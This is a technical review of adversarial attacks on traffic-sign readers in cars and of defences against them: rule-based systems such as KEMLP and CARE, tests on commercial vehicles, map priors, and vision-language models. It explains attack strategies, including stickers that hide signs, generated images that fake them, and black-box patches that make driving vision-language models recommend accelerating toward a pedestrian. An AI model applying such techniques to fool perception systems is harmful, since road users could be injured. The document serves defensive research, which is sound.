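On 1,000 road photographs, the best of 30 pairs of models detected PGD attacks on one of its two models with an AUC of 0.999. The models in these pairs had similar designs, which makes the result surprising because attacks transfer easily between similar models. The attacks disrupted both models but produced different false objects in each, and this mismatch revealed the attacks.

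Chen and colleagues also built an adaptive attack that rewards agreement between the two models. For one pair, the average score was 0.91 on clean images, at most 0.10 under attacks on one model, 0.34 under attacks on both, and 0.52 under the adaptive attack. The AUC against the adaptive attack was still 0.95, but the researchers acknowledged that the attack's design could be improved.

These attacks corrupted detections across the whole image, whereas an altered sign may change only one label. If both models find the same 20 objects and disagree only about the sign, the score is 19/20, or 0.95, which is above the average for clean images. Chen and colleagues report detecting a printed patch that interfered with sign detection, but a checker for misread signs would need a separate score for each sign. Even separate scores would fail if both models gave the sign the same wrong label.

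Vision-language models, which learn from images together with text, could overcome the limits of SCENE-BERT's small vocabulary. Such a model can recognise stop lines, road works and a boat on a trailer without a separate class for each. Recent defences have mostly used these models for purposes other than judging whether a sign fits its scene. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) measure how strongly an image matches a fixed set of general descriptions. A small network then checks the scores for unusual patterns, such as very different scores for closely related descriptions, or large changes in the scores after a slight change to the image. Their tests included attacks designed with the detector in mind, but used general image collections such as CIFAR-10, not road scenes. *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) compares images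 with stored examples of adversarial patches, which gives little indication of whether a sign belongs at a junction.

Others use language to improve the sign reader itself. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, trained classifiers to match written descriptions of each sign. The descriptions are needed only during training, so the finished classifier runs at its usual speed. The training used no adversarial examples, and the tests covered physical attacks with shadows, natural light and printed patches. Accuracy rose by up to 12.5 percentage points under the shadow attacks and 13.2 points under the natural light attacks. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (2025) uses fine-tuned vision-language models to read signs directly and tests them on attacks that were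 absent from their training, though such attacks are easier to withstand than ones designed for the model.

*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested an adversarial patch on vision-language models for infrared cameras. The patch fooled the undefended model 94% of the time. Adversarial training reduced the original patch's success rate to 15%, but after the researchers optimised the patch again for the retrained model, it succeeded 78% of the time.

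## Can rules about shape and content correct a fooled classifier?

The stickers in the standard experiment changed the classifier's label, but the sign still had eight sides. A driver who knows that only stop signs are octagonal could identify it from its outline alone. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) builds a defence on this kind of knowledge. Its system, KEMLP, uses both an ensemble and priors. Several models examine the sign, and a formula that includes a prior for each label combines their outputs.

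### Two detectors for the same octagon

KEMLP's main classifier is GTSRB-CNN, one of the two networks that Eykholt and colleagues fooled. Eighteen auxiliary models check properties of the sign's border or content. GrabCut, an older image-processing method that uses no neural network, first separates the sign from the background. For a border check, the system keeps only the border pixels, and a small network tests whether they form, for example, an octagon. For a content check, it keeps only the edges of the symbols inside the border, and a network tests for digits or an arrow.

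Rules connect these properties to the labels in two directions:

- A *permissive* rule runs from property to label: "if octagon, then stop". Its detector must rarely report an octagon by mistake, but it can afford to miss some real ones.
- A *preventative* rule runs from label to property: "if stop, then octagon". Its detector must rarely miss a real octagon, because a miss counts against a genuine stop sign.

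KEMLP therefore has two octagon detectors of the same design. Gürel and colleagues trained one to be strict, with a heavy penalty for false alarms, and the other to be lenient, with a heavy penalty for misses.

The system covers 12 of the 43 German signs in the benchmark, with one rule of each kind per sign. Six of the signs, including stop and yield, have a border that no other sign in the set shares. The speed limits of 20, 50 and 120 have the same border, so their permissive rules rely on the digits. To cover all 43 signs, experts would have to design many more detectors and rules by hand.

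### From rules to probabilities

KEMLP combines the outputs in a *factor graph*, a network in which each factor measures how well a few values fit together. Here each factor connects the final label to the output of one model. Every possible label o gets a score:

score of o = b_o + w_main × [o is the main classifier's label] + sum over all rules r of w_r × [o is consistent with rule r]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities.

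Suppose the main classifier reads an altered stop sign as "speed limit 50". Both octagon detectors find an octagon, and the other detectors find neither a red circle nor the digits 50. The main classifier has a weight of 2, each rule has a weight of 1.5, and the biases b_o are zero.

| Factor | Score for "stop" | Score for "speed limit 50" |
|---|---|---|
| The main classifier's label | 0 | 2 |
| If octagon, then stop | 1.5 | 0 |
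| If stop, then octagon | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| If the digits 50, then speed limit 50 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| If speed limit 50, then red circle | 1.5 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 5 |

The margin of 1 gives "stop" a probability of 73%. Without the rules, "speed limit 50" would have had a probability of 88%. But if the stickers also make the digit recogniser detect a 50, "stop" loses 1.5 points and its probability falls to 38%. In this example, the attacker has to fool only one auxiliary model as well as the main classifier.

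The main classifier contributes 2 points whether its confidence is 40% or 99.99%, because KEMLP uses only the classifier's label. A high-confidence error is therefore no harder to correct than a low-confidence one, which is an advantage over multiplying the classifier's probabilities by a scene prior.

The bias b_o accounts for how common each label is. Gürel and colleagues fitted it to the training images, so it contains no information about the location, but a scene prior could replace it. If stop signs were 50 times as common as this speed limit at the junction, the bias would add 3.9 to the margin. The sign would then have a 97% probability of being a stop sign in the case where the digit recogniser is fooled.

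### How KEMLP learns its weights

Training sets the weights and biases to maximise the probability of the correct labels in the training set. The main classifier is almost always right on unaltered signs, so it would get a dominant weight and the rules would have little effect. To prevent this, Gürel and colleagues replaced the main classifier's label with a random wrong one in a fixed share of the training examples.

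These simulated attacks leave the auxiliary outputs the same as on clean images. The system therefore learns to treat the detectors as reliable during an attack, although their reliability then is in question.

The share of simulated attacks also affects the results. Gürel and colleagues tried 11 values from 0 to 1 and reported the best, which was 0.4 for stickers, 0.8 for pixel attacks on the main classifier and 0.2 for natural disturbances such as fog. A car would have to use one value without knowing which kind of attack to expect. With the share fixed at 0.5, the rules still improved accuracy consistently across 46 combinations of attack and setting, so picking the best value does not explain the whole gain.

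### What does the theory guarantee?

The theory describes each detector by two numbers, a truth rate a and a false rate e. For the permissive octagon rule, a is the share of stop signs on which the detector finds an octagon, and e is the share of other signs on which it finds one. For the preventative rule, a is the share of other signs on which it finds no octagon, and e is the share of stop signs on which it finds none.

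A good detector has a high a and a low e, on both clean and attacked signs. With a as the lower of the two truth rates and e as the higher of the two false rates, the best weight for the detector is at least

ln( a × (1 − e) / ((1 − a) × e) )

For a = 0.75 and e = 0.25, this is 2.2. If attacks reduced a to 0.5 and raised e to 0.4, it would fall to 0.4.

The proofs assume that the models' errors are independent once one knows the true label and whether the sign is under attack. In the simplest case, there are n detectors of each kind with the same a and e, and stop signs and other signs are equally common. The main classifier is right on every clean sign and wrong on every attacked one. If half of the signs are under attack, its label is worthless and gets a weight of zero. Gürel and colleagues give this bound for the detectors:

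accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−2n(a − e)²)

With a − e = 0.5 and five detectors of each kind, the bound is about 92%. However, the proof contains a mistake. It uses an inequality for sums of independent variables and counts n of them, but there are 2n detectors. The corrected bound is

accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−n(a − e)²)

which gives only 71% in the same example. The true accuracy for a = 0.75 and e = 0.25 is higher than either bound, at 95% if ties are broken at random. With 20 detectors of each kind, though, the published formula puts the error below 0.005%, while the true error is about 0.04%. The main conclusion survives the correction, since accuracy still approaches 100% as n grows, provided that a is larger than e.

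Another theorem gives a condition under which KEMLP is guaranteed to outperform its main classifier. Suppose the main classifier is right on all clean signs and 5% of attacked ones, clean and attacked signs are equally common, and a − e is again 0.5. The condition then requires 15 detectors of each kind. The system that Gürel and colleagues tested had only one rule of each kind per sign, so the theorem does not guarantee its results, though they are still evidence about KEMLP.

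### Altering border and content together

The independence assumption is reasonable for an attack on the main classifier alone. An attacker who wants to defeat KEMLP would look for stickers that at once fool the classifier, disguise the octagon and suggest a digit. The classifier and the detectors would then fail on the same signs.

Suppose such stickers make all ten detectors fail together on 20% of attacked signs, and the detectors' remaining errors are independent and just common enough to keep *a* at 0.75 and *e* at 0.25. The detectors then get only 80% of attacked signs right, down from 95%. As with any shared failure, adding more detectors would not help.

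KEMLP's detectors perform different tasks, but they all depend on GrabCut to find the sign, so an alteration that disrupts GrabCut could affect every border and content check. All the yes-or-no detectors also use the same network design as the main classifier.

The attacker can also choose an easier label. Changing the label from "speed limit 20" to "speed limit 120" doesn't break the border rules, so the attacker only has to fool the main classifier and the digit recogniser. A stop sign is one of the easiest signs to defend this way because none of the other 11 labels fits an octagon.

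### Results on road signs

For the sticker test, Gürel and colleagues replaced the German stop signs in their data with American ones. They pasted the stickers from Eykholt and colleagues' experiment digitally onto 40 images of stop signs, rather than printing them. The main classifier alone classified two of the 40 correctly (5%), while the system with the rules classified 35 correctly (87.5%). Because the sample is so small, the system's true rate with the rules could be anywhere from about 74% to 95%.

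They also tested pixel changes on 3,888 images of the 12 signs, using 1,000 steps of PGD. In both tests they compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and training on images partly covered by adversarial patches. The table gives robust accuracy for some of these classifiers, with and without the rules.

| Training of the main classifier | Stickers, alone | Stickers, with rules | Pixel changes up to 8/255, alone | Pixel changes up to 8/255, with rules |
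|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 87.5% | 43.1% | 71.8% |
| Adversarial, limit 8/255 | 37.5% | 90% | 71.8% | 81.6% |
| Adversarial, limit 16/255 | 50% | 90% | 71.9% | 85.6% |
| Patches of 5 by 5 pixels | 90% | 100% | 28.8% | 68.0% |
| Patches of 7 by 7 pixels | 32.5% | 100% | 9.8% | 63.4% |

The rules improved every classifier in the table. But the single classifier trained on small patches correctly classified 36 of the 40 stickered signs without rules, one more than KEMLP with an ordinary main classifier. Under pixel changes, adding rules to the ordinary classifier gave the same 71.8% as adversarial training alone. Training one model suitably therefore did as well as the rules against a known type of attack, and combining the two did better still.

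The rules work against many types of attack, whereas patch training left the classifier weak against pixel changes and adversarial training did little against an attack that added artificial fog. Under the stronger fog attack, the rules raised the accuracy of the classifier trained at 8/255 from 23.6% to 64.0%. They also helped without an attack, raising the ordinary classifier's accuracy under changes in contrast from 57.6% to 72.4%. This gain is the most trustworthy because natural disturbances are not designed to fool several models at once.

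On clean signs, the rules lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy slightly, from 99.4% to 98.3%. They raised accuracy from 84.5% to 94.7% for the classifier trained at 16/255, because they corrected many of the errors that adversarial training had introduced.

### What the attacks left out

Every white-box attack in these experiments used only the main classifier's gradients. The attacks therefore targeted the whole defence of each single classifier in the table, but only one of KEMLP's 19 models. Gürel and colleagues explain that a standard attack on the complete system is impossible because GrabCut and some other steps provide no gradients. Attackers have overcome a similar obstacle in the CrossMax rule from "Ensemble everything everywhere".

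When the limit on pixel changes in these partial attacks rose from 16/255 to 32/255, the ordinary main classifier's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points, from 13.5% to 3.6%, while the accuracy of the system with rules fell by 23 points, from 48.9% to 26.1%. The main classifier's additional errors are unlikely to account for all of the second drop, so the larger changes probably disrupted the detectors too, even though the attacks did not target them.

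Gürel and colleagues ran one black-box attack that indirectly took the whole system into account. They trained a substitute network to imitate KEMLP's labels, attacked the substitute, and tried the altered images on KEMLP. At 8/255, KEMLP with the ordinary classifier was still right 76.2% of the time. Gürel and colleagues took the similar pattern of results under black-box attacks as a sign that gradient masking did not explain all of the robustness. But the substitute was a single network without GrabCut or separate detectors, so attacking it is a poor way to find alterations that would fool KEMLP's parts together. The stickers were an even weaker test because Eykholt and colleagues designed them years before the rules existed.

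The rules slightly lowered accuracy in some black-box tests. In one test that used a substitute for the main classifier alone, they reduced the accuracy of the classifier trained at 16/255 from 73.2% to 70.5% against the largest pixel changes.

### Certifying rules and the cost of exact inference

An adaptive attack can reveal weaknesses, but its failure does not prove that a system is robust. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, looked for proofs, called certificates, that no alteration within a stated limit changes a decision. In their design, neural networks called sensors estimate the probability of each property, and a *Markov logic network* combines these probabilities using weighted rules.

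KEMLP treats the detectors' outputs as fixed, so it calculates only 12 scores. A Markov logic network also allows for detector errors. It assigns a score to every combination of true and false properties, then adds up the scores of the combinations in which the label is "stop". With 32 yes-or-no properties there are about 4.3 billion combinations, and with 163 there are about 10⁴⁹. Exact calculation is #P-complete in general, which puts it in a class of counting problems with no known efficient solution. Yang and colleagues proved that checking the robustness of the result is at least as hard.

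Their certificates therefore assume that exact calculation is feasible, as it is for small or simply structured sets of rules. They first bound how much an alteration can change each sensor's probability, and then the worst combined effect of these changes on the final answer.

One test used photographs of 18 kinds of primate and rules such as "an ape is not a monkey". For alterations of length 0.5, with sensors trained on noisy images, adding the rules raised the share of cases with a certified correct answer from 47.6% to 82.9% when the attacker could affect 10% of the sensors, and from 46.4% to 55.8% when the attacker could affect half. The second case is closer to a road sign with stickers, but it still favours the defence, because every sensor processes the same altered image.

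Each sensor's weight is its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so one very confident sensor can outweigh several others, as it can when a system averages log-odds. Suppose the main sensor wrongly assigns "speed limit" a probability of 99.99%, and another sensor assigns a probability of 100% to the sign not being circular. A rule with a weight of 1.5 can reduce the odds of "speed limit" only from about 10,000 to 1 to about 2,200 to 1, so correcting the error would take seven such rules. A weight of 1.5 is realistic, since *COLEP* (2024), a later system that combines rules with certified sets of possible labels, uses it for every rule.

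### CARE: rules at a larger scale

*CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces the exact calculation with an approximation. It represents each property as a node in a graph and connects properties that appear in the same rule. A *graph convolutional network* passes information along these connections to estimate the corrected probabilities, which takes time proportional to the number of connections. Training alternates between fitting this network to the rules and adjusting the rules' weights.

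CARE certifies the result by adding random noise to many copies of the image and taking the most common answer. The certificate treats all the sensors and rules as one classifier, so it covers every alteration of the image up to a given size, including those that affect all the sensors at once. This avoids the main weakness of the KEMLP experiments.

With this stricter measure, the benefit for road signs was small. On the same 12 signs, at an alteration length of 0.4, CARE certified correct answers for 84.4% of 486 test images, compared with 83.3% for the best competing method. The difference is about five signs. The gains were much larger elsewhere:

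| Task and alteration length | Best method without rules | CARE |
|---|---|---|
| 12 road signs, 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| 50 kinds of animal, 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| 50 five-letter words, 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |

The number of useful properties probably explains much of the difference. For animals, CARE had 85 attributes such as "furry", 28 groups such as "big cat", and 1,590 rules. It certified 29.2% of the animal images at this length with only 10 of the extra sensors, 40.8% with 30 and 57.8% with 70. In the set of words, any three letters are enough to identify the word, so an attacker has to change several letters. A road sign has only a border, a colour and a symbol or a few digits, and CARE had 20 extra sensors and 58 rules for signs. The best competing method was also much stronger on signs, so there was less room for improvement.

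CARE did little better than a weighted ensemble without rules on signs under actual attacks, even though these again targeted only the main sensor. With alterations of length 1.2, CARE was right 58.8% of the time and the ensemble 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues report an attack on all the sensors together only for the words, where CARE remained well ahead of the other methods. That result is encouraging, but words have far more redundancy than signs.

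The certificates also require a lot of computation. For each road sign, CARE ran 21 neural networks on each of 100,000 noisy copies of the image, for a total of 2.1 million network runs. A car could make an uncertified prediction with far fewer copies, but it could not produce certificates like these for every frame.

### Choosing rules and acting on them

A rule is useful only if it separates one sign from the others. As *COLEP* points out, "if stop, then octagon" would be worthless if every sign were octagonal. Rules need not come from an expert. A stop sign detector in *Explainable and Trustworthy Traffic Sign Detection for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023) extracts colour, shape, text and digits from images, then learns a logical rule from a few examples.

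*Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) uses rules about colour, shape, symbol and text to identify German signs. For example, a red triangle with a road-narrows symbol indicates a road-narrows warning. Requiring several properties to fit makes an error easier to trace, but stickers can still alter more than one of them.

*SafeAuto* (2025) applies a Markov logic network at a later stage, to the car's decisions. It takes rules from the California driver's handbook, such as "if there is a stop sign, stop or slow down", and learns a weight for each. Such a rule can correct a planner that ignores a stop sign the car has recognised. If the classifier has mistaken the stop sign for a speed limit sign, however, the rule does not apply, so driving on does not violate it.

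## What protects the sign readers in real vehicles?

Almost all the defences described so far ran on research models, whose weights the testers could inspect. The sign reader in a commercial car is closed, so an attacker usually has to design stickers on a different model and hope they also fool the car's. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) measured how often they do.

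### Thirty tests on four cars

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they disclosed only that the four are among five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car could detect only stop signs, two could detect only speed limit signs, and one, which they call C2, could detect both, so there were five sign readers to attack.

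The team chose three published hiding attacks that had already fooled models other than their original targets: the detector version of RP2, SIB ("Seeing isn't Believing") and FTE ("Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles"). They rebuilt all three because nobody had released the code. They designed each attack once on YOLO and once on Faster R-CNN, which gave 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations. They drove towards each altered stop or 25 mph sign three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

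The cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run. Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect, so the success rate was 6.67%. In the original papers, the same attacks had fooled unfamiliar models 51.6% of the time on average. The two successful combinations both fooled C2's stop sign reader, which missed the sign in all three runs with RP2 stickers designed on Faster R-CNN and in all three with SIB stickers designed on YOLO. RP2 had fooled unfamiliar models only 18.9% of the time in its original tests, so this commercial reader was easier to fool than the research models. C2's speed limit reader withstood all six attacks.

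Three runs leave a lot of uncertainty about each combination, since an attack that fails three times could still have a true success rate of up to 63%. The low speed also helped the cars find the sign. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres from the starting point to the sign, so it has far more frames to work with than at 30 mph, when the same distance takes less than four seconds. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the US in 2023, but this assumes that every model of a brand behaves like the one they tested.

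The attacks were not adaptive either. A determined attacker could rent a car of the target model, try many designs and keep the ones that work. Even without this, two of the six ready-made designs worked against C2's stop sign reader.

### Signs that the car remembers

To find a design feature that might explain the failures, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot where it had stood. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present in every trial. Ordinary tracking between frames usually keeps a detection for less than three seconds. The researchers call the longer memory *spatial memorisation*, meaning that the car stores a detected sign's type and position until it passes that position.

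This memory makes hiding a sign much harder, because the attack has to work every time the car has a chance to detect the sign. An appearing attack has to work only once. If an attack works with probability q at each of m independent chances, the overall success rates are

hiding attack: q^m

appearing attack: 1 − (1 − q)^m

If there are 20 chances, a hiding attack must work at every one, so an attack that works 90% of the time at each chance succeeds overall about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). An appearing attack needs to work only once, so an attack that works 10% of the time at each chance succeeds about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰).

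| Success at each of 20 chances | Hiding attack overall | Appearing attack overall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0% | 88% |
| 90% | 12% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 82% | almost 100% |

The number of chances is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, divided by the distance the car travels while storing the sign. At 25 mph, with a sign visible from 30 metres, a car that needs 0.13 seconds to store it has 20 chances, and one that needs a second has fewer than three.

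Success also varies with distance, and a hiding attack can fail overall if it works poorly over just one range of distances. In a white-box test, RP2 almost always hid a stop sign from YOLO beyond 20 metres, but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. Its average over all distances was 56.8%, but after allowing for memory, Wang and colleagues estimated an overall success rate of 6.6%. For the hiding version of SIB, the estimated overall rate was 45.1% in white-box tests and 12.4% on models that the attacker had not used. For the appearing version, the estimates were 87.6% and 64.2%.

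In Wu and colleagues' outdoor test of AdROD, the patch had no effect beyond 12 metres, so a car with spatial memorisation would probably have stored the sign before the patch began to work.

But memory cannot fully explain the 28 failures. The one car without memory withstood all six attacks on its stop sign reader, while C2, which has memory, missed the stop sign under two of them. Wang and colleagues could not look inside the cars to find the other causes.

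### Frames that fail together

The formulas assume that the chances are independent, but successive frames show the same stickers in nearly the same light. Suppose the stickers work at every chance on the 60% of approaches with favourable light, and at 75% of chances on the other 40%. They still work at 90% of chances on average, but a hiding attack now succeeds on about 60% of approaches instead of 12%. An appearing attack that never works on 60% of approaches and works at 25% of chances on the rest succeeds on about 40% of approaches instead of 88%. Dependence between frames therefore makes hiding attacks more likely to succeed and appearing attacks less likely.

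Appearing attacks have nevertheless worked very well on commercial cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or street art but that detectors label as road signs. They drove two commercial cars past the pictures ten times in each scenario. One car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a "Children Crossing" sign, and the overall success rate was 97%. Only 21% of 121 people surveyed took the pictures for real signs.

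The difference between 97% and 6.67% fits the arithmetic, but it does not measure the effect of memory alone, because the two studies used different attacks, signs and cars. How early the car recognises a sign also matters. In a simulation, Ma and colleagues' false stop sign made the car stop in all ten trials. SIB's never did, because the car recognised the pattern only at short range, too late to affect its driving.

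### When a stop sign becomes a speed limit

A stop sign misread as a speed limit sign combines both kinds of attack, because the real sign disappears and a false one takes its place. Wang and colleagues did not test this case, but they point out that the outcome depends on whether a later reading replaces the one in memory.

Suppose the car has 20 independent chances and reads "speed limit" at 90% of them and "stop" at the other 10%. There are at least three ways to design the memory:

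- If the car keeps its first reading, the attack succeeds 90% of the time.
- If each new reading replaces the old one, only the last reading counts, and the attack again succeeds 90% of the time.
- If the car keeps both labels and obeys "stop" whenever it has read it at least once, the attack succeeds only 12% of the time.

The third design is the safest for a real stop sign, but it also makes false stops easy to cause. An attacker who can make the car read a speed limit sign as "stop" in 10% of its readings would stop the car 88% of the time. The first two designs also differ when an attack's success depends on distance. Stickers that work from far away but fail close up would defeat a car that keeps its first reading, but would usually fail against one that keeps its last.

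### The map as a prior

Some cars carry a digital map that serves as a scene prior. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets requirements for intelligent speed assistance, a system that displays the current speed limit and either warns a speeding driver or holds the car's speed down. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) states that the system became mandatory on new vehicles in the EU in July 2024.

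The camera reads the numbers on signs, including temporary signs at road works. The map and satellite positioning show what type of road the car is on and whether it is in a town, which determines the general limit where no sign shows a number. The Commission accepts that a map with the boundaries of urban areas and the positions of the main motorways may be enough. It does not prescribe a technology, but describes the combination of camera, satellite positioning and up-to-date maps as the state of the art.

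When the camera and map disagree, the Commission's principle gives a real numerical speed limit sign precedence over any other information in the vehicle. This makes sense at road works, where the map is likely to be wrong. But it also requires the system to ignore the map whenever the camera reports a number, even if the mapped limit is far more likely to be correct, which helps an attacker who alters the number on a sign.

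The principle applies to signs that are actually there, so a manufacturer can still check whether a reading is plausible. Many manufacturers seem to skip even the simplest check. Thatcham Research, a British organisation that assesses cars for insurers, drove three cars on real roads, and all three displayed limits that do not exist in the UK. Awan lists readings of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Thatcham's engineers recommend filtering out such values. This filter would be a very basic scene prior, and an attacker could get around it by choosing a limit that exists.

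If the system cannot determine the limit, it has to signal this to the driver. It may also show an assumed limit with a question mark, which is a useful form of abstention. Reading the limit too low causes a needless warning or a slowdown, which the driver can override with the accelerator, while reading it too high suppresses a warning the driver needed.

### What the approval test measures

To gain approval, a system must show the correct limit over at least 90% of the distance on a test drive, and at least 80% on each of three types of road. The European Commission requires this performance only for signs without significant damage or vandalism, so the test does not measure resistance to stickers. The regulation mentions manipulated signs as a source of confusion and leaves the driver responsible for obeying the law. Relying on the driver is reasonable when the system only advises, but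 less so when cruise control follows the reading, because a false limit can then make the car brake or accelerate sharply.

Measuring by distance also hides many errors. The worst car in Thatcham's tests showed the correct limit over 91.3% of the distance, but at only 74.3% of the points where the limit changed. The best was correct over 98.4% of the distance and at 90.3% of the changes. Long stretches with a constant limit raise the distance figure, although the driver most needs a correct reading at the changes. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, is adding road tests of about 1,200 miles in at least three countries, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*.

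### What happens when the map is old

Manufacturers that rely on maps must offer updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years. The system must stay reliable for 14 years, but some owners will probably stop installing updates after the seventh, when manufacturers may charge for them.

A map becomes a weaker prior as it ages, so the system should give it less weight. Suppose 2% of speed limits change each year. A one-year-old map is right on 98% of roads, which supports odds of 49 to 1 in favour of the mapped limit. After eight years without an update, it is right on about 85%, and the odds fall to about 6 to 1. A system that still used odds of 49 to 1 would often overrule correct readings of new signs.

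Kia acknowledges these problems in *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, a page of its online owner's manual. The page lists map and positioning errors, new roads and road works among the conditions that can affect the system. Kia also warns that the system can mistake numbers or pictures on other signs for a speed limit, which is an accidental version of an appearing attack.

The EU rules cover speed limits but not stop signs. Unlike a prior over labels, a map that recorded every stop sign could reveal a hiding attack, because the car would expect a sign that the camera fails to find. Such a map would need more detail than the coarse maps the Commission accepts.

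Maps did not make the 28 attacks in the American study fail. The test signs stood on a car park roof, where no map would list them, and Wang and colleagues found no evidence that cars from 12 of the 13 brands known to offer sign reading combine the camera with other sources.

### Adding a second kind of sensor

A different kind of sensor helps if the alteration affects only the camera. *Lidar* measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. Stickers hardly change a sign's shape, so a lidar with fine enough resolution could still detect an octagonal board that the camera had misread or missed. It could also show that a supposed sign is part of a large billboard. But it cannot distinguish two round signs with different speed limits by their shape, so lidar is much more useful for protecting stop signs than for reading numbers.

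An attacker can also interfere with the second sensor. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that jammed cameras, lidar and radar or fed them false signals. A single object can affect two sensors at once. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* cites a 2021 study by Cao and colleagues, *Invisible for both camera and LiDAR*, of physical attacks on systems that combine the two. To fool both, an attacker has to alter a property they both measure, such as an object's shape. This is harder than printing a sticker, but because it is possible, camera and lidar failures are not independent. Cao and colleagues' attack hides objects from detection, so we can infer little from it about how often a lidar would correct a misread sign.

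### A vision-language model as a second reader

A cheaper option is to give the same camera image to a second, very different model. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs* proposes running a vision-language model alongside a car's existing networks. The study used six small models from 2023 and 2024, fine-tuned to read German signs, choose a steering direction and detect vehicles. It reports that attacks reduced their accuracy by less than 8% on average, compared with 33% to 74% for conventional networks.

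The vision-language models lost more accuracy on signs, on average, than on the other two tasks. When each model was trained for signs alone, an attack that casts shadows on signs lowered its accuracy by 8.6 to 15.8 percentage points. The two conventional sign classifiers lost much more, falling from 94.9% to 55.8% and from 96.2% to 23.1%.

The three attacks came from earlier work on conventional networks, and the study reports none optimised against the vision-language models. The results therefore show that these attacks transfer poorly to a different type of model, which is useful against an attacker who does not know about the second reader, but they leave open how the models would fare against one who does. The same limitation applies to MohajerAnsari and colleagues' small classifiers trained with written descriptions, because the team developed every attack on two fixed networks that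 were not among the classifiers they were defending. Even so, accuracy under RP2 stickers on German signs rose by only 1.9 to 5.1 points.

The study also did not test the proposed combination of old and new models. The better conventional classifier misread 44.2% of shadowed signs, and NVILA, a vision-language model trained only for signs, misread 14.0%. If their errors were independent, both would misread 6.2% of signs. If NVILA failed only on signs that the other model also misread, both would be wrong on 14.0%, and combining them would be no better than using NVILA alone.

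Speed is another obstacle. Driving systems usually aim to process an image in under 100 milliseconds. On a server-class graphics processor, one of the models, LLaVA-7B, took 851 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 12 metres. NVILA took 80 milliseconds, but it needs about 15 gigabytes of storage, and a car's computer is much less powerful than a server. Storing the weights of LLaVA-7B with less precision, a common way to save memory, made it slower.

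### Do attacks transfer between driving models?

If manufacturers adopt vision-language models, attackers will design attacks on them. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, three models that recommend driving actions. In a driving simulator, they placed adversarial patches on a bus shelter beside a pedestrian crossing and on a motorway billboard. The patches were meant to make the models recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian or steering towards a barrier.

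Fernandez and colleagues treated the models as black boxes. They tried small random changes to a patch, observed how the model's output changed, and adjusted the patch in the more successful direction. Each patch took about 6,000 queries. The patches succeeded 72% to 86% of the time on the model used to design them and 58% to 74% on the other two.

The paper's transfer rate of 73% to 91% is the success rate on the new model divided by the success rate on the original one, so it does not mean that the patches fooled other models up to 91% of the time. Some of the published ratios are too low by this definition. At the crossing, the patch designed on LeapVAD succeeded 71.7% of the time on LeapVAD and 72.1% on OmniDrive. That gives a ratio slightly above 1, but the paper lists 0.85.

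Combining the models' predictions reduced the attacks' success rate by 8 to 15 percentage points, but the attacks still worked 58% to 64% of the time. Fernandez and colleagues attribute more than three quarters of the weakness to the models' image-processing components, which are closely related in at least two of the three models. Using different language models therefore adds little diversity when the image processing is similar. The patches also worked in most frames as the vehicle approached the sign, so voting across frames would often confirm the error.

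These results contrast sharply with the small drops reported for fine-tuned models, and much of the difference comes from the choice of attack. One study used attacks from a different family of networks, and the other designed its patches on vision-language models. The tasks also differed, since Fernandez and colleagues measured driving advice in a simulator, not sign labels. A conventional network and a vision-language model could still make a better pair than two vision-language models, but measuring how much better would require a joint attack on both.

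Attacks on such models are already common in research. *NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites several, including one that misleads vision-language models with patches on road signs. The paper's defence checks the image for evidence of an attack, then greys out suspicious patches or adds a corrective instruction to the model's prompt. The average improvement was 3.83% against patches and 1.06% against changes spread over the whole image.

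### Attacks outside tests

Wang et al. and Ma et al. describe only attacks that researchers carried out, and neither reports an attack on a sign reader in ordinary traffic. This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because both groups ran experiments and did not search accident or police records. Attackers have used simple adversarial examples elsewhere, as in the fraudulent web pages that NIST describes.

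An attack on a sign reader would also be hard to recognise. Cars misread unaltered signs often enough that a driver would probably take a wrong limit for an ordinary fault. Records may also be missing, because the EU rules forbid speed assistance systems from keeping data on individual speeding incidents unless the system needs the data to work or another EU vehicle law requires it. Even if investigators found stickers on a sign after a crash, they would have to establish what the car had read.

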